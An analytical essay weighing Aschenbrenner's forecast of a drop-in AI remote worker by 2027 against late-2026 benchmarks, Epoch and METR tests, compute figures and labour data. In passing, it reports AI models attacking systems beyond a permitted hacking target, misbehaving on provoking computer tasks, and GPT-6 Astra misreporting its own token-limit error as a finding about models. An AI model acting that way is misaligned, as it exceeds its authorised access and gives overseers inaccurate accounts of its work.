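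The comparison with immigrants is also weak on accountability. A skilled immigrant can hold a professional licence, sign a contract and be sued for negligence. A firm that replaces her with an agent has to find someone else to take that responsibility. But this barrier depends on what courts, regulators and customers will accept, and competitors may be tempted to save money by supervising their agents less.

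Narayanan's later statements partly allow for Aschenbrenner's view. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) breaks with the past. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September, he predicted that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden change, because people would keep the "interstitial tasks" that are essential but hard to specify. Aschenbrenner disagrees, because his worker is supposed to handle whatever a project turns out to need, including tasks nobody thought to write down.

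If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI could still arrive in 2027, but its economic effects would come gradually, and AI companies would find it much harder to recover the cost of a trillion-dollar cluster.

### Whether an employee is the right picture

AI companies and policy researchers have used similar language. Cal Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* begins with a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents might join the workforce that year. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour lists "drop-in remote workers" as one prediction of what advanced AI could become.

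A commenter on LessWrong worried that picturing AI as a remote worker could influence what laboratories build. A laboratory that sets out to replace an employee may give its system more independence than the work needs. The commenter still found it useful to think of AI as a colleague, and often did so to avoid underestimating it, but preferred to switch between seeing it as a worker and as a tool. They thought the best picture was probably somewhere in between.

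The comment draws on Eric Drexler, a researcher who has argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, instead of one agent that pursues its own goals. In an insurance company, one service might extract the facts from a claim, another compare them with the policy and a third draft the letter. Staff could check each result before it went further, and no single system would run the whole department. Drexler's approach is arguably safer, but somebody has to divide up the work and connect the services, which is the schlep that a drop-in worker is meant to avoid.

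Patel's December essay probably contains the best argument against relying on services alone. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her next small task would need another model. Patel thinks that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. If he is right, firms will want something like an employee even if tools are safer.

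A second commenter on LessWrong objected that companies define jobs on the assumption that people will fill them, so asking for an AI employee may only preserve an old habit. A firm might do better to ask what work it needs done. This seems right for some jobs, such as copying figures from one system to another, which exist only because the systems aren't connected. The objection is weaker for a job like account manager, where clients want someone who knows their history.

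Comparing AI to an employee can also make it seem more ordinary than it would be. Copies of a model could pool what they learn, giving one system experience of thousands of jobs at once, which no employee could have. Karpathy, who uses the same comparison, told Patel that developers are building something more like "ghosts" than animals, because models learn by imitating what people have written. A model's success at a difficult human task therefore doesn't guarantee success at an easier one, whereas a person who could solve a Millennium Prize problem could probably book a flight.

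Even so, the picture has the great advantage that an employer can check it. OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, calls it a category error to test for this in a laboratory, because the result depends partly on how society chooses to use AI. It is much easier to check whether an agent can do Patel's taxes, or edit his videos well after six months. A single success wouldn't establish AGI, but forecasters who disagree about almost everything else could agree on whether it had happened.

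### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

In 2026, Kokotajlo moved two of his forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that he had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that he and his co-authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They changed their forecast mainly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They also gave a 35-65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That capability is very nearly Aschenbrenner's broadest test of AGI, and the deadline is the same.

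Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much slower path. Patel (2026) brought him and Kokotajlo together on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary lists Erdil's estimate as around 20%, while Erdil said 10-20% in the conversation.

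Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers will find much more efficient methods, and that weaknesses such as slow learning will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. His median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

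## How close AI agents had come by December 2026

By December 2026, a year before Aschenbrenner's deadline, AI agents could complete some software projects that would take a skilled person more than three working days. The best of them also did about two in five freelance projects at least as well as a professional. But when Epoch AI tried six leading models on the work its own staff do, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

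### Working alone for weeks

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on tasks and then giving the same tasks to the model. The horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

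Aschenbrenner's worker can spend weeks on a project. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is about three times the current horizon of 27 hours, or about 1.6 doublings away. If the trend holds, agents will reach 80 hours around May 2027, 160 hours (four working weeks) around late August, and about 350 hours (nearly nine working weeks) by the end of December. On this simple extrapolation, his prediction would come true four months before the end of 2027.

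But half of the attempts at a month-long task would still fail. A manager could run each task three times, which would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. However, a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same things, and she would still have to work out which of the three results was good.

The horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are systematically off. METR leaves people's failed attempts out of those figures, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

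METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work will vary by several orders of magnitude. A horizon three orders of magnitude below 27 hours would be less than two minutes. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee would often be quicker, so an agent that completes a 27-hour task may replace much less than 27 hours of her work.

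OpenAI came closer to measuring an ordinary working day by estimating how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents also did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

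These figures suggest that an agent at OpenAI has an even chance of finishing a task of roughly two hours, which is less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The rate of improvement looks much closer to METR's. An agent's success rate falls by about 10 percentage points each time the length of the task doubles, and the success rate at each length rose by more than 20 points in seven months. The length of task an agent could finish at a given success rate therefore doubled about twice in that time, or once every three and a half months.

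| Starting point | Reaches 80 hours | Reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 27 hours, November 2026 | May 2027 | Late August 2027 |
| The same, if 27 hours is 2.3 times too high | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| About 2 hours on OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | May 2028 | September 2028 |

All three rows assume a doubling every 3.6 months and a success rate of only 50%. The last row is the roughest, since a researcher may step in after changing her mind, even if the agent hasn't failed. But it is probably the best guide to when a firm could leave an agent alone for a month, and it misses Aschenbrenner's date by most of a year.

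Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more pessimistic. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is nearer to what an employer needs. For the best model in September 2026, he calculates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The ratio is probably too high, because he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index, and METR later measured about the same horizon at a success rate of only 50%. But the 12-minute estimate doesn't depend on that reconstruction, and few managers would consider an agent a remote worker if they could rely on it only for tasks that short.

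### Freelance projects and an employer's standard

Outside software, the best test of remote work is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent passes a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures were due to poor work, and more than a third to incomplete or malformed files.

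Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%. Anthropic published that result with the model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), alongside scores of about 21% for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the two Claude models fits the advice in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which found Fable no better than Opus for most everyday purposes and recommended it for long or difficult tasks. After a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, the 2025 score is no longer a good reason to dismiss AI as a freelancer.

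Epoch AI set a stricter test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work against the requirements it would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In October the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong et al. still count this as failing, because a person would have to find and fix every mistake.

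In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher could easily set the token limit too low, but a decent one would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

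Fable 5.2's 41% pass rate on freelance projects is compatible with its passing none of Epoch's tasks. A freelance client describes a single job to a stranger, so the brief should contain most of what the agent needs. Epoch's staff share a house style and a sense of which questions are worth asking, and much of that is hard to write down. The scoring also differs, because the index counts the projects on which an agent does well enough, while Epoch asks whether it could hand over a type of task altogether. An agent that met 82% of a task's 20 requirements would still leave three or four for someone else to fix.

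METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training a model to choose good research questions is hard because the value of a choice may take months to become clear.

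### Thinking, using a computer and settling in

Aschenbrenner thought chatbots needed to think for longer, use a computer and learn about their employer. Developers have made the most progress on longer thinking. He equated a million tokens with about four working weeks of human thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's price as $50 per million output tokens, so by that measure a month of thinking now costs less than many people earn in two hours. The conversion is less useful than it was in 2024, because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps than its predecessor.

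Agents have also become much better at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks in ordinary desktop software, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. OpenAI also used an offline version of the test, which excludes much of an office worker's day. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1%.

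An employer also has to trust the agent with its accounts. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would attack anything beyond the permitted target. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. When OpenAI chose computer tasks to provoke bad behaviour, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, down from 22%. An agent that handles hundreds of tasks a week would need a much lower rate, although ordinary work should provoke misbehaviour less often.

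Onboarding is the hardest of the three to assess. OpenAI has partly addressed Patel's complaint that agents lose important details when they summarise a long session. In Codex, its coding product, Astra can keep notes as it works and search earlier parts of the session for details the notes missed. Astra also uses long contexts much better than the previous model did. It scored 96.3%, against 73.8%, on a test of picking out the right passage from several similar ones in texts of half a million to a million tokens.

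This gives an agent a good filing system, which would help a new employee, but it doesn't mean the agent gets better at the job. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, and the model crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a simple, clean chart. The model had the examples in its context but didn't pick up what they had in common.

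Slow learning in general doesn't seem to be the explanation. On ARC-AGI-3, a test much like the one Patel suggested, a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed no more moves than people did. But in a game, a player gets a clear signal when she wins. Nobody had given Fable a score for clutter, and a new designer would have to learn to notice it from colleagues' subtle reactions.

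### A smaller training bill than he expected

Aschenbrenner forecast that by the end of 2027 developers would train models with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his forecast implies between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, which is under five times as much as GPT-4. Some of these models advanced the frontier when they came out.

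Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Aschenbrenner also counted algorithms, and his guess that the drop-in worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4 looks very good now. His straight-line projection of raw computation, which was supposed to be the safest part of his forecast, looks worse. So far, agents have come about as far as he expected with much less training computation than he thought they would need, though other companies may have trained larger models and his forecast still has a year left.

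This makes Aschenbrenner's 2027 date harder to judge from the size of the clusters. If most of the progress came from better algorithms, a delay in building data centres might not delay the drop-in worker by much. But a company that has paid for chips and a power supply knows roughly when they will arrive, and it can't order better algorithms in the same way. Kaplan still thinks computation may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

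### Jobs and the sonic boom

Aschenbrenner expected economic value to jump once firms could onboard an agent. There was no sign of such a jump across the economy by December 2026, but Epoch has seen a very small one in its own work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A firm can hand a task over once a model is that reliable, but until then a person has to check everything and saves little time. Hong and colleagues expect a much larger economic impact as models cross this threshold on more tasks, which could come suddenly, like a sonic boom, if many tasks cross it together, or gradually if they don't.

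Investors expect a great deal of Anthropic, which was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press. The valuation is weak evidence of what agents can do now, because a share price depends mostly on profits a company has yet to earn.

The employment data are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employee numbers.

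Both findings fit what agents can do. New graduates often get the well-defined tasks that agents handle best, and they don't yet have the knowledge of the firm that makes experienced colleagues hard to replace. But French hiring began to diverge in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and couldn't have replaced many people, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A firm may also hire fewer graduates because AI helps its existing staff work faster, without using AI as a drop-in worker.

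### A virtual intern

OpenAI says it already has a junior version of the worker for AI research, the job that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, three months after the date in the essays.

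Anthropic's strongest public model isn't a full researcher either. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. It also estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI would then have sped up progress about 1.7 times, compared with the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner expected from full automation.

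In a November 2026 letter to his fund's investors, Aschenbrenner described current models as a "virtual intern", adopting the word OpenAI uses, and said he expected three years' worth of progress in 2027. An intern is far less capable than the expert coworker in his essays. Three years of progress in one would put the whole field at the top of METR's range for Anthropic. He may be right, but he invests the investors' money based on his views about AI, and the fund had just lost most of its value when he wrote the letter.
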